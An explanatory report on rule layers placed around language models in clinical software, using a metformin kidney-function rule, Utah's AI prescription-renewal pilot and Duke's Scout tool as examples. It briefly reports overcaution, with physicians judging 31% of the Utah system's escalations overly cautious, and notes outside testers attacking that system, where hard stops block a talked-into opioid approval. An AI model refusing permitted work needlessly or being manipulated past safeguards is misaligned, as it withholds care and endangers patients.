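# Expert rules that constrain language models in clinical software: how to write, maintain and evaluate them

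## What a clinical rule layer is and why it is placed around a language model

Clinical decision support is software that advises a doctor, nurse or pharmacist while they care for a particular patient. It might warn that two drugs interact, point out an overdue blood test or suggest a treatment. For most of its history, this software ran on rules that people wrote. Since about 2023, developers have also built it on large language models. These programs learn from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next, which lets them summarise a chart, answer a doctor's question or draft a treatment plan. *From Guardrails to Compilers* (Zheng, Chua and colleagues) describes such systems at work in intensive care units, rare-disease clinics and tumour boards, the meetings where specialists decide on a cancer patient's treatment.

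A model's draft can be fluent and wrong, so many developers place a rule layer between the model and its user or the patient record. The rule layer consists of explicit rules and the software that runs them. In this report, the rule layer "overrules" the model when it withholds or changes the model's output. A clinician "overrides" a rule or a recommendation when she sets it aside for one patient.

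Clinical rules in software are much older than language models. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford University in the 1970s, used several hundred if-then rules from infectious-disease specialists to suggest antibiotics. It never went into routine use, partly because doctors had to type in each patient's details. The Arden Syntax, a standard format for medical rules from around 1990, eased that problem by tying each rule to data already in the hospital's computers. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, count it among the early frameworks for running clinical rules on structured data. Most doctors have encountered such rules as drug-interaction alerts in prescribing software, which have a mixed record. Zheng and colleagues cite override rates of about 90% for alerts that were not tailored to the individual patient, and a 2024 trial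 in intensive care in which better-tailored alerts reduced the use of dangerous drug combinations.

Older rule systems needed structured inputs, but much of a medical record is free text. Newer hybrid systems use a language model to extract facts from that text, then apply rules to them. *Expertise Is What We Want* (Al-Dajani, Duchicela and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, built at the US company Color Health to find tests that newly diagnosed cancer patients still need. A model answers a list of questions from the record with yes, no or unknown, and logical formulas over those answers pick the tests. Other designs let the model write freely and check the result afterwards. *Neuro-symbolic LLM Integration in Clinical Medicine*, a systematic review of systems that pair models with explicit medical knowledge, was motivated by researchers' inconsistent descriptions of how the parts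 fit together and by unclear trade-offs in deployment.

### The metformin rule

The example from here on is the rule "do not recommend metformin when eGFR is below 30 mL/min/1.73 m²". Metformin is a common tablet for type 2 diabetes. eGFR, the estimated glomerular filtration rate, measures how well the kidneys filter blood, and laboratories usually calculate it from a blood test. The kidneys clear metformin from the body, so when they fail the drug accumulates and raises the patient's risk of lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that can be fatal.

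The rule agrees with the current US label. A-S Medication Solutions' *METFORMIN HYDROCHLORIDE tablets* (2026), one repackager's label for the generic drug, lists an eGFR below 30 as a contraindication. The label is more detailed than the rule. It does not recommend starting the drug when eGFR is between 30 and 45. If eGFR falls below 45 in a patient already taking the drug, the doctor should weigh the benefits and risks of continuing, and if it falls below 30, the patient should stop. The label also gives instructions for scans that use iodinated contrast, surgery, heavy drinking and liver disease.

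The rule is correct but incomplete. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a benchmark of simulated doctor-assistant exchanges, includes a test case in which a patient with an eGFR of 35 takes 500 mg of metformin twice a day, and the physician asks whether it is safe to continue. The rule does not fire in this case, but that is not evidence that continuing is safe.

Within its range, the rule only compares one number with another. A language model answers from statistical associations in the text it learned from, and it can hold the right association without using it. In *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025) gave six models a case very close to the example: a 68-year-old woman with an eGFR of 25 on 1000 mg of metformin twice daily, and a statement that the treatment should help her and protect her kidneys. One answer named the contraindication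 and rejected the statement. Another answer to the same text missed the danger and called the statement neutral. The models averaged 4% accuracy on problems of this type, yet five of the six scored at least 96% when asked directly whether claims such as "this dose is contraindicated" were true. This gap between knowing a fact and applying it is a more durable finding than the 4% figure, which is a poor guide to current systems because the test had only ten items per task and a strict labelling scheme, and the models are now old.

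The problem persists in later models. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote linked pairs of cases in which one detail, such as age, pregnancy or kidney function, decides whether a medication rule applies. Across 28 models, mean accuracy fell from 63.6% on ordinary fixed cases to 45.1% on the altered ones. The best performer, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered both cases correctly in 48.3% of pairs. Models often acknowledged the changed detail in their written reasoning but kept the old warning in their final answer. All-or-nothing scoring of the multiple-choice options lowered these figures, and stronger models have come out since. Still, a rule that fires when eGFR is below 30 cannot keep an old warning in this way, because it stops firing if the patient's eGFR recovers to 50.

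### One request, from record to clinician

Suppose the doctor of that 68-year-old woman asks an assistant for a diabetes plan.

1. The software pulls her diagnoses, medicines, test results and recent notes from the electronic health record and passes them to the model.
2. The model writes a draft plan, which includes metformin.
3. The software collects the patient facts that the rules need. A patient fact is a single value with its date and source, here an eGFR of 25 from last week's laboratory report. The software also has to recognise that the draft recommends metformin, which may appear under a brand name or inside a combination tablet.
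4. The rule executor, ordinary deterministic software, compares 25 with 30, and the rule fires.
5. The rule layer returns a verdict. It can allow the draft, send it back to the model with the broken rule named so that the model tries again (a repair), block it, or escalate it, which means withholding the draft and passing the case to a clinician. Here a repair seems the natural choice.
6. The doctor reads the second draft, now without metformin, and decides what to prescribe.

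Real systems apply the rules at different stages. In *Medi-Gemma* (2026), a hybrid that draws on hospital records, fixed safety rules check the finished answer before the clinician sees it, much as described above. Lu and colleagues run the rules earlier. The model extracts facts, the executor picks the applicable branch of the guideline, and the model then writes a recommendation within that branch.

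A sound rule most easily produces a wrong result at step 3. Lu and colleagues kept their executor unchanged and gave it worse inputs. With structured facts, its choice of treatment scenario matched the clinicians' plans in 67.0% of lung cancer cases. With a free-text patient profile and a cancer stage inferred by the model, agreement fell to 24.7%. Similarly, if an executor receives an eGFR of 52 for a patient whose eGFR is 25, it will always allow the metformin.

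### Who writes, who reviews and who overrides

"Clinician in the loop" can mean at least three jobs, and a system may have one of them without the others.

Rule writers make a decision in advance for every patient the rule will apply to. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026) describes this work unusually clearly. Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology defined and finalised four safety checks for a mental-health chatbot, one of which requires any reply to someone in crisis to include a recognised crisis resource. The engineers built the part that extracts facts and chose the default for uncertain facts, which the clinicians later agreed to keep. The paper describes only the rules as "clinician-led", and other projects would do well to limit the term in the same way.

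A reviewer decides what should happen to each output that the rule layer escalates. She might find that the eGFR in the record belongs to a different admission, correct it and release the draft. Her decision applies only to that output and doesn't change the rule. Someone has to be on duty to review these cases. *ClinGuard* (2026), a governance framework for clinical AI, requires every pathway to have a named owner and escalation route.

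The treating clinician is the person who overrides a rule, and her reason may be something the rule cannot take into account, such as a patient who has tried every alternative. Zheng and colleagues would permit this only for what they call soft norms, with a recorded rationale and a named signer, and would class an override that lacks either as a system failure. In this report, a named clinician may set aside a soft rule with a recorded reason, but the model's output may never break a hard rule. The ban on metformin below an eGFR of 30 is a hard rule, and the label's advice against starting it between 30 and 45 would make a reasonable soft rule.

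Frequent overrides may be a sign that a rule needs changing, but an override alone is not a reason to repeal it. *ClinGuard* tracks the override rate for each pathway. When the rate passes a ceiling, its operators try an adjusted threshold in the background, which goes live only after clinicians have reviewed it.

### Reasons for keeping the rules outside the model

Medical guidelines keep changing after a model's training ends. Al-Dajani and colleagues count more than 200 updates in a single year to the cancer guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of US cancer centres. A developer can edit a rule directly, whereas retraining a model is slow and may disturb other behaviour. A developer can also paste the new guideline into the model's prompt, but this was less accurate than using rules in a test by Lu and colleagues. When they copied the guideline's entry rules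 word for word into the prompt, the model chose the right treatment scenario in 59.5% of cases, against 79.9% for the executor on the same inputs. Asking the model to reason step by step did not help. The models they tested were small, at seven or eight billion parameters, and a frontier model might close much of the 20-point gap.

Hospitals also differ from one another. Lutz, Teigman and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Anchored Evaluation of Large Language Model Disposition Recommendations for ED Chest Pain*, compared models' advice on where emergency patients should go next with one hospital's own policy. Giving the models the policy improved agreement, but the remaining errors shifted from too much caution to too little, mostly because the models used an observation pathway that the hospital does not have. A rule that restricts the output to destinations the hospital has would catch that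 mistake. Al-Dajani and colleagues let a hospital layer its own policy over national guidelines, with the local rule taking priority where they disagree.

The usual argument for a fixed answer is that a model may respond differently when asked the same question twice, as in the metformin example above. A model can also misapply a rule in the same way every time. Lyu and colleagues gave the text of their rules to a Llama 3.3 model acting as judge, and it returned the same verdicts in three repeated runs. Its verdicts called for adding a crisis resource to 55 of the 65 replies that already contained one. When the researchers asked the same model only whether a resource was present, it found one in 54 of those 55.

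Replacing the model is another source of instability, and one that does not affect a fixed rule such as the metformin threshold. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 made unsafe or premature recommendations on 20.6% of cancer guideline questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on 20.9%, compared with 4.2% to 7.7% for seven models that were more cautious. Those two were among the most recent in the sample, so a hospital that upgrades may get a model that is more decisive and less safe.

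The remaining argument for explicit rules is that they can be audited, which is probably their clearest advantage. In the system of Lyu and colleagues, anyone can recompute a verdict from a named rule and sixteen facts. The facts can combine in only 393,216 ways, so Lyu and colleagues could also run the rules on every combination, which nobody can do with free text. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026), a preprint, makes the general point that a statistical guardrail's pass rate on a sample of cases guarantees nothing about cases outside the sample. However, the guarantee that rules offer covers only what happens once the facts are in, and those facts may still come from a model.

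### What the rules cost

Rules are brittle. Al-Dajani and colleagues describe translating guidelines into code as slow and error-prone, because guidelines are written for professionals who fill in gaps and resolve contradictions without noticing. Zheng and colleagues concede that rigid encoding can create a false sense of precision. For example, a patient's eGFR may be 29 one day and 31 another without any real change in kidney function, yet the metformin rule forbids the drug at 29 and permits it at 31.

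A rule also covers only the situations its writers foresaw. Under metformin's label, a patient with an eGFR of 50 who is about to have a scan with iodinated contrast should stop the drug at or before the scan. The example rule allows a recommendation to continue it, because nobody wrote a rule for contrast. Adding one is easy, but as rules multiply they start to depend on each other, and each change requires more revalidation. This upkeep is a long-standing criticism of rule-based systems, and adding a language model does not remove it.

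A rule layer can also withhold acceptable outputs, which are called false blocks. Lyu and colleagues tested their system before and after a revision on 500 prompts that looked risky but that most of a panel of guard models had classified as harmless. The share of replies blocked rose from 6.0% to 16.0%. The changed rules accounted for a net 6 of the 50 extra blocks, and a reworded prompt for extracting the facts accounted for the rest. On the one check that the researchers could score against clinicians' labels, the rule layer wrongly flagged a crisis in 48.1% of cases, compared with 28.4% for the language-model judge. This was partly deliberate, because the system treats an uncertain crisis signal as a real one.

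These drawbacks are a reason to be selective about what becomes a rule. Zheng and colleagues propose encoding only the parts of a guideline that are close to deterministic, such as clear contraindications, and handling the passages that call for judgement less strictly. They present no working system, but the metformin label gives a rough idea of where the line might fall, since "below 30" is easy to encode, unlike "assess the benefit and risk of continuing".

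## Choosing what becomes a rule and writing it

A hospital that wants to encode only the clear-cut parts of its guidelines first has to find them. Zheng and colleagues sort the constraints that already govern clinical work into six classes, which make a useful checklist for a team looking for candidate rules. Theirs is a vision paper, so nobody has yet tested the classes in working software.

| Class | Example |
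|---|---|
| Guideline contraindications and indications | No cetuximab for metastatic colorectal cancer with an activating KRAS mutation |
| Coding integrity | A laboratory measurement must not carry the code of a disease |
| Provenance and audit | Each claim in a recommendation must trace back to a record, a guideline section and a time |
| Constraints from the patient's own history | No plan that depends on transfusion for a patient who has declined one |
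| Governance and data sharing | A search for similar patients at other hospitals must respect privacy law and data agreements |
| Uncertainty and contestability | An oncologist may depart from the guideline when no standard treatment remains |

Cetuximab is an antibody that blocks EGFR, a receptor through which some tumours receive signals to grow. (Software that ignores case could confuse EGFR with eGFR, the kidney measure.) An activating mutation in the KRAS gene keeps the growth signal on downstream of the receptor, so blocking the receptor does not help. Zheng and colleagues write the rule as a forbidden combination of three values: the gene variant, the drug class and whether the draft recommends the drug. When all three match, their planned software would replace the recommendation with a warning and log the event.

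The metformin rule belongs to two classes. Its authority comes from the drug's label, as with a guideline contraindication, but software must look up the patient's latest laboratory result to apply it. The rule forbids metformin when a patient's eGFR is below 30. At the same threshold, a rule from Zheng and colleagues forbids only the standard dose of drugs that the kidneys clear. Merging the two rules would either allow metformin at a reduced dose or forbid many drugs that these patients can safely take in smaller amounts.

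A candidate that belongs to a class is worth encoding only if the record holds the facts the rule would test and clinicians agree on the answer for nearly every patient it would cover. Most doctors would accept the metformin label's warning about heavy drinking, but records of alcohol intake are often vague or missing. When a patient's eGFR is below 45, the advice is to weigh the drug's benefits and risks. The eGFR is in the record, but careful doctors may disagree about what to do.

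### Hard and soft rules

Zheng and colleagues count contraindications, coding errors and dangerous interactions as hard constraints. These are more difficult to separate from soft norms than their main example suggests. In 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration approved cetuximab together with adagrasib, which blocks the G12C mutant form of KRAS, for some patients with previously treated colorectal cancer. A hard rule against cetuximab for every activating KRAS mutation would stop the model from recommending this combination.

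It seems better to keep the rule hard and write the exception into its condition: no cetuximab with an activating KRAS mutation, unless the mutation is G12C and the plan includes a drug that blocks it. If the rule were soft, an oncologist could set it aside for this exception, but also for the many patients whom cetuximab cannot help. Foreseeable exceptions belong in the rule itself, with overrides reserved for reasons its writers could not anticipate.

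A rule should be hard only if the clinicians who approve it cannot describe a patient for whom breaking it would be right. Making the wrong rule hard can harm patients. Researchers ended one trial of a nearly absolute prescribing alert early because it delayed treatment that patients needed. A hard rule on a model's output is less restrictive, since the doctor can still write the prescription herself. The ban on metformin below an eGFR of 30 can be a hard rule because doctors have other diabetes drugs for these patients. The advice against starting metformin at an eGFR between 30 and 45 should allow exceptions, because a doctor might reasonably start a low dose in a patient whose kidney function is stable and who cannot take the alternatives.

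### Forbidden lists and permitted lists

The metformin rule belongs to a forbidden list, which lets the model recommend anything the list doesn't rule out. A permitted list lets it recommend only what is listed. The two differ most in cases nobody anticipated. A forbidden list lets the model recommend a new drug until someone writes a rule against it, while a permitted list blocks the drug until someone adds it. If the software fails to recognise a brand name for metformin, a forbidden list lets the model recommend that brand to a patient with failing kidneys. A permitted list would block it for everyone, including patients for whom it is a good choice.

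Permitted lists therefore suit narrow tasks in which a refusal does little harm, such as renewing a prescription when a doctor can take over. They work poorly for an open-ended assistant, because no team could list every sensible answer to a doctor's question. Such an assistant can still use a permitted list for one field of its answer, such as which of the hospital's wards a patient should go to.

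A system with a list of permitted drugs still needs prohibitions, because a drug on the list can be wrong for a particular patient. Metformin, for example, is a reasonable entry, but it is contraindicated for a patient with an eGFR of 25.

### Utah's list of 192 drugs

Utah has published a permitted list in full. In a pilot that began around the turn of 2026, the company Doctronic uses an AI system to renew prescriptions for state residents, and the state has agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, sets the terms. The system may renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed it, but it may not start a drug or change a treatment. It may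 renew only the 192 drugs on a list that comes with the agreement.

The list covers common long-term medicines, including blood pressure tablets, statins, antidepressants, contraceptives, inhalers and metformin. It also includes some drugs with less room for error, such as the anticoagulants apixaban and rivaroxaban and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide. The agreement explicitly excludes controlled substances. Warfarin, insulin and lithium are not on the list, and the agreement does not give reasons for individual drugs. Doctronic says in *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* that it also leaves out injectables and short-course antibiotics.

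Some press accounts of the exclusions do not match the list. Medical Economics (2026) reported that the pilot leaves out drugs that require regular laboratory monitoring, but the list includes metformin, levothyroxine and spironolactone, which all need periodic blood tests. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, the pilot excludes pain management drugs, yet the list includes ibuprofen, naproxen and celecoxib.

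Entries on a permitted list need to be as precise as prohibitions. Most entries on the list give only an ingredient, the diagnoses it treats and a broad class, without a dose or form. Medroxyprogesterone is listed for contraception, for which it is normally an injection, so the list alone would permit a type of product that Doctronic says it excludes. Another entry is a headache combination containing butalbital, a barbiturate that can cause dependence, although the company proposed to focus on drugs with low abuse potential.

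The agreement sets out three phases of physician review:

- For the first 250 patients, a physician licensed in Utah reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision after the fact.
- From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary first published in *JAMA Health Forum*, also gives the figure of 250 patients, but Becker's Hospital Review reports that physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The list has nine classes, so by Becker's account physicians would check 2,250 prescriptions in advance. Under the agreement, 250 patients spread over 192 drugs average little more than one patient per drug, so physicians might never see a renewal of a less common drug before the system starts to issue it alone.

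The system must also pass some cases to a physician, for instance when pharmacy records show a newer prescription with a different dose, or when clinical complexity exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds". The agreement does not specify those thresholds or set an eGFR limit for metformin, but it does require the system to ask whether the patient has had the appropriate blood tests. Doctronic says it screens for contraindications through a commercial drug database, but this check can catch failing kidneys only if the software has a kidney test result. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the state should make access to the patient's health record a condition of the pilot.

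Missing laboratory values seem to matter in practice. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. The system escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of the escalations overly cautious. These figures are weak evidence of safety because Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing and the sample was small, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes. The physicians also judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered, so they could have missed a problem its questions didn't cover. The state has since begun an independent review.

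The firmest rule in the pilot excludes controlled substances. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reports that outside testers who attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, but that hard stops prevent it from dispensing controlled drugs without authorisation. A fixed list is most useful here because, if a patient talked the model into approving an opioid, software that checks the list separately would still block the prescription.

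### Who proposes, approves and owns a rule

Utah's pilot also led to a dispute over how it was approved. Doctronic's clinical team drew up the drug list, and the state's AI office granted the agreement in consultation with the licensing division. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only afterwards. In April the board asked the state to suspend the pilot and argued that people with medical backgrounds should review every such proposal before a pilot starts. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed physician reviews every refill in the first phase. That doesn't answer the board's point, because a physician who reviews refills can reject a bad one but doesn't decide whether a drug such as flecainide belongs on the list.

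Anyone who works with a system should be able to propose a rule, because the people who notice an error often lack the authority to fix it. At Duke University Health System, a tool called Scout uses a language model to search and summarise patient records. In April 2026, clinicians evaluating a discharge-summary prompt found that the model sometimes misread doses in free text and added them up wrongly. The output looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical notes could spot the mistake. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team told the model to copy medication details word for word and banned dose calculations. The ban first applied to one prompt and later became part of the instructions that govern every use of Scout.

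Approval should be narrower than proposal, and stricter the more patients a rule affects. Duke applies this idea to prompts that users save for reuse:

| Users | What the prompt needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | The user checks every output |
| About 1 to 5 | Over 85% success on accuracy, completeness and relevance, across at least 5 patient cases |
| About 6 to 20 | At least 30 evaluated runs, teaching material and central review |
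| All eligible users | Governance approval and continuing automated checks |

By August 2026 users had saved 752 prompts, of which two had completed the last step. Yeh and colleagues recommend letting anyone write prompts as long as the software logs every use, because restrictions had pushed users to develop prompts in personal documents that nobody oversaw. This is sensible for a tool that does not recommend treatment, but it would be a poor policy for hard rules, because an error in a hard rule affects every patient it covers and no clinician can override the rule. A hard rule needs approval from a clinician with authority over that area of care, and a second person should confirm that the code matches the approved wording.

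Once a rule is running, its owner is responsible for watching for changes in its source, hearing complaints about it and deciding when to propose a revision. A post makes a better owner than a named individual, since people leave. Michelle Mello of Stanford, quoted by TechTarget, warns that vendors may make large changes to an accepted tool without the scrutiny it first faced. Utah partly guards against this by requiring the office's director to approve in writing any amendment to Doctronic's proposal. The state will have more such changes to watch, since *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists further pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI.

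### What the record of a rule must hold

A rule's record should let a newcomer work out what the rule does, where it came from and who can change it. For the metformin rule it might read like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Condition | Most recent eGFR, from a final result no more than 12 months old, is below 30 mL/min/1.73 m² |
| Action | Withhold any recommendation to start or keep taking metformin; escalate if the condition is unknown |
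| Scope | All patients and clinics; every product that contains metformin, including combination tablets |
| Exceptions | None (hard rule) |
| Source | US metformin label, contraindications section, with its revision date |
| Owner | Lead diabetes pharmacist |
| Version | 1.0, with the approvers' names and the date |
| Review date | 12 months after approval, or as soon as the label changes |
| Expiry | 18 months after approval |

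An expiry date has opposite effects on permissions and prohibitions. Utah's agreement lapses after 12 months unless the state extends it, which it can do once, and the system then loses its legal protection for renewing drugs. If a metformin prohibition lapsed in the same way, the model could recommend the drug to anyone, and no error message would show that the rule had stopped firing. An expired prohibition should instead send every metformin recommendation to a clinician until someone renews or retires the rule. The resulting backlog would also give the hospital a strong reason to review the rule on time.

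### The metformin rule in English

The short version, "do not recommend metformin when eGFR is below 30", leaves several things for a programmer to guess. A full version might run:

> If a draft recommends that a patient start or keep taking any product containing metformin, at any dose, and the patient's most recent final eGFR result from the past 12 months is below 30 mL/min/1.73 m², withhold the recommendation. If the available facts do not settle whether this rule applies, pass the case to a clinician.

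The words "start or keep taking" keep the rule from firing on a draft that tells the doctor to stop metformin. "At any dose" makes the rule cover reduced doses too. The 12-month limit comes from the label, which calls for an eGFR at least once a year in everyone taking the drug and more often in patients at risk of kidney problems, such as the elderly. A hospital could reasonably choose a shorter limit for inpatients.

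### The rule with three truth values

The last sentence of the English version requires a logic with a third value besides true and false. Let M stand for "the draft recommends metformin" and K for "the most recent eGFR is below 30". Each can be true, false or unknown, and K is unknown if the patient has no eGFR result from the past 12 months. The draft breaks the rule when both are true:

B = M and K

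The usual way to calculate with unknowns comes from the logician Stephen Kleene. True counts as 1, unknown as ½ and false as 0. "A and B" takes the smaller of the two values, "A or B" takes the larger, and "not A" is 1 minus the value of A.

If the eGFR is missing and the draft recommends metformin, B is the smaller of 1 and ½, which is ½ (unknown), so the case goes to a clinician. If the eGFR is missing but the draft does not mention metformin, B is the smaller of 0 and ½, which is 0 (false), so nobody has to review the case. When the patient's eGFR is 80, the draft cannot break this rule, even if the software cannot determine whether a muddled sentence recommends metformin. The third value therefore limits escalations to cases in which the missing or uncertain fact could change the answer.

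If a rule can only be true or false, a programmer has to treat a missing eGFR as one or the other, which is easy to do by accident. In SQL, the database query language, comparing an empty value with 30 gives unknown, but a filter keeps only the rows for which the comparison is true. A query for patients who must not take metformin would therefore leave out everyone without a kidney test. A second query for patients with an eGFR of 30 or above would leave them out too.

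An old result is harder to handle than a missing one. Suppose the last eGFR on record is 25, from 19 months ago. It is too old to rely on, but ignoring it would be unsafe because chronic kidney disease seldom improves much. Treating it as unknown works well enough, because the draft still goes to a clinician, who can see the old value and order a new test. A recent result is more dangerous if the patient's kidney function has changed since the test. An eGFR of 60 from last month is within the 12-month limit, but it is unreliable if the patient has since had an acute kidney injury. The hospital could add a condition that makes K unknown after such an event.

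### The rule in code and as a table

Clinical Quality Language, or CQL, is a standard language for writing medical logic that software can run on health records. Zheng and colleagues list it among several formats that researchers have developed over two decades for guidelines that computers can interpret. They suggest that hospitals reuse shared guideline packages, each fixed to a stated version, so that they need not each encode the same guidelines from scratch. In outline, without the header and data conversions that working code needs, the metformin rule looks like this:

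```
define "Recent eGFR":
  Last([Observation: "eGFR results"] R
    where R.status in {'final', 'amended', 'corrected'}
      and R.effective during Interval[Now() - 12 months, Now()]
    sort by effective)

define "eGFR below 30":
  "Recent eGFR".value < 30 'mL/min/{1.73_m2}'

define "Rule broken":
  "Draft recommends metformin" and "eGFR below 30"

define "Verdict":
  case
    when "Rule broken" is null then 'escalate'
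    when "Rule broken" then 'repair'
    else 'allow'
  end
```

CQL writes unknown as "null" and follows the three-valued logic above. If the patient has no recent eGFR, the first definition is null, and so is the comparison with 30. Without the line that tests for null, an unknown result would reach "else" and the software would allow the metformin. The value of "Draft recommends metformin" comes from other software that reads the draft, and that software can make mistakes.

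Few clinicians can check code, so the people who approve the rule should also see it as a decision table:

| Draft recommends metformin? | Latest eGFR | Age of result | Rule broken? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 25 | 1 week | True | Repair |
| Yes | 52 | 3 weeks | False | Allow |
| Yes | None | – | Unknown | Escalate |
| Yes | 52 | 19 months | Unknown | Escalate |
| Yes | 25 | 19 months | Unknown | Escalate |
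| No | None | – | False | Allow |
| Unclear | 52 | 3 weeks | False | Allow |
| Unclear | 25 | 1 week | Unknown | Escalate |

Each row is a case that a doctor can agree or disagree with. Another rule may still stop a draft that this one allows, which raises the question of which rule takes priority when they conflict.

### Rules that language models draft

Writing rules takes up a lot of clinicians' time, and a language model might save some of it by producing the first draft. *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems* (Sivasothy, Bingham and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts from eight models with rules that clinicians at Alfred Health in Melbourne had helped to write. The clinicians were senior doctors in emergency, trauma and infectious-disease medicine, and their rules came from PiMS, a system for monitoring COVID-19 patients. PiMS rates each set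 of symptoms and vital signs as red, amber or green, or as "uncertain" if data are missing. The researchers had 3,277 such ratings from 109 patients.

In the first part of the study, the prompts did not specify which facts the rules should use. In one, the model was told that it was a clinician and asked to write "COVID-19 pandemic intervention monitoring rules in Python code". The researchers wanted rules for triaging patients who already had COVID-19, but the models produced rules for screening people for it, partly because most of the prompts did not mention triage.

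In the second part, the researchers gave the models the variables and scales from PiMS and tried several prompt styles, repeating each experiment ten times. They ran the rules on the patients' data and counted how often the rating matched PiMS's. Average agreement ranged from 31.6% to 70.7% for the ordinary models and reached 81.7% for the best of the three reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The reasoning models' drafts had from 3 to 94 rules, compared with 41 in PiMS.

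Even the best-scoring drafted rules disagreed with the clinicians' rules on about 600 of the 3,277 ratings. The measure counts every disagreement equally, although rating a red patient green is far more dangerous than rating a green patient amber. But the clinicians' rules are only one reasonable way to triage these patients, so some disagreements may not be errors. All eight models are now old (the newest are Grok-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet), and current ones would probably do better. Nobody outside the team can repeat the second part exactly, because the researchers withheld its prompts to protect intellectual property.

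Sivasothy and colleagues conclude that models can supply a workable first draft and save clinicians time. The first claim seems fair, but the study did not measure anyone's time. Checking a plausible draft of 94 rules could take longer than writing 41. The results do suggest a division of labour in which clinicians choose the facts and the levels, a model drafts the conditions, and clinicians approve each row of the table. A current model would probably get the threshold of 30 for metformin right without help. Reviewers should check most carefully for what a draft leaves out, such as combination tablets, how old a result can be, and what to do when there is no result.

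### Rules that users write in their prompts

Many clinicians already write rules without calling them that. Yeh and colleagues studied 80,465 tasks that 2,635 users gave Scout over 11 months and found conditional instructions in 19.1%. One user wanted a one-line medical history that left out cancer and organ transplants if the patient had had neither. Another asked for brain imaging and lumbar puncture results if the referral was for suspected high pressure around the brain. In 15.1% of tasks, the prompt included instructions for handling missing data, such as writing "N/A" in any field the model could not fill.

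These figures are approximate because a language model assigned the labels and the researchers did not estimate how accurate they were, although a physician developed and reviewed the labeling scheme. The researchers also coded the two features separately, so the figures cannot be used to work out how many conditional prompts had no instruction for missing data. The examples mostly control what goes into a summary, as expected of a tool that does not recommend treatment.

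More elaborate logic, such as nested conditions and named variables, was much more common in reused prompts. It appeared in 25.3% of tasks that ran a saved prompt and 19.2% of those that repeated an unsaved prompt for another patient, but in only 4.0% of the rest. So some clinicians are already maintaining small rule sets, nearly all outside central approval. Like guideline text pasted into a prompt, these rules work only if the model follows them, and they protect only the patients of the person who wrote them. But if many users independently write the same condition, it is a good candidate for a proper rule, and Duke could find it in Scout's logs.

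## Getting the patient facts a rule needs

Even a carefully written rule can give the wrong result when one of the facts it uses is wrong. This happened nationally at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, in ordinary prescribing checks that involved no language model. From October 2020, hospitals on its new record system sent wrong identifiers for mail-order drugs to a shared database. When patients with these identifiers in their records later visited a hospital on the old system, the software there used them to check new prescriptions for interactions, duplicate drugs and allergies, so those checks did not work as intended.

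*Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues* (2024), a report by the VA's Office of Inspector General, found that the problems went undetected for more than two years. Testers had checked that the data reached the database, but not that it was still accurate when doctors at the older sites used it. The department considered about 250,000 patients at risk from these problems and related faults found later, and could not say which of them had been harmed.

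For the metformin rule, the software can get the eGFR wrong, or its date, or whether the draft recommends the drug.

### Finding the value

Laboratory results usually have their own fields in the record, with a test code, a unit and a time, so ordinary software can read an eGFR directly. The software needs a language model only for facts recorded solely in free text, such as a result from another hospital, heavy drinking or a recent kidney injury.

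Current models read such text fairly well. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026) used two of Google's smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to help turn about 300,000 hospital discharge summaries into tables. Three doctors then compared the output with the original text in 171 cases for each section of the summary.

| Section of the summary | Single items correct | Whole section correct |
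|---|---|---|
| Medications on admission | 99.3% | 95.4% |
| Discharge medications | 97.2% | 84.8% |
| Past medical history | 95.2% | 72.8% |
| Laboratory, imaging and other results | 92.2% | 89.5% |

About half of the errors across all sections were omissions, such as insulin missing from a patient's list of medicines. Invented facts were rare, at 14 of 13,744 judgements. The scores exclude items that the doctors found ambiguous. These made up 24% of judgements on discharge medications, largely because the summaries did not give complete doses.

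Doses are harder to extract than drug names. *Knowledge-augmented Agentic AI for Mental Health Medication Information Seeking* (2026) reports a test on patients' own posts about psychiatric drugs, in which the top F1 score for drug names was 0.969, while the models' scores for doses ranged from 0.523 to 0.751. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and invented items. Patients describe doses more loosely than doctors do, so clinical notes should be easier. Even so, a rule that applies "at any dose", like the metformin rule, avoids relying on one of the less reliable facts.

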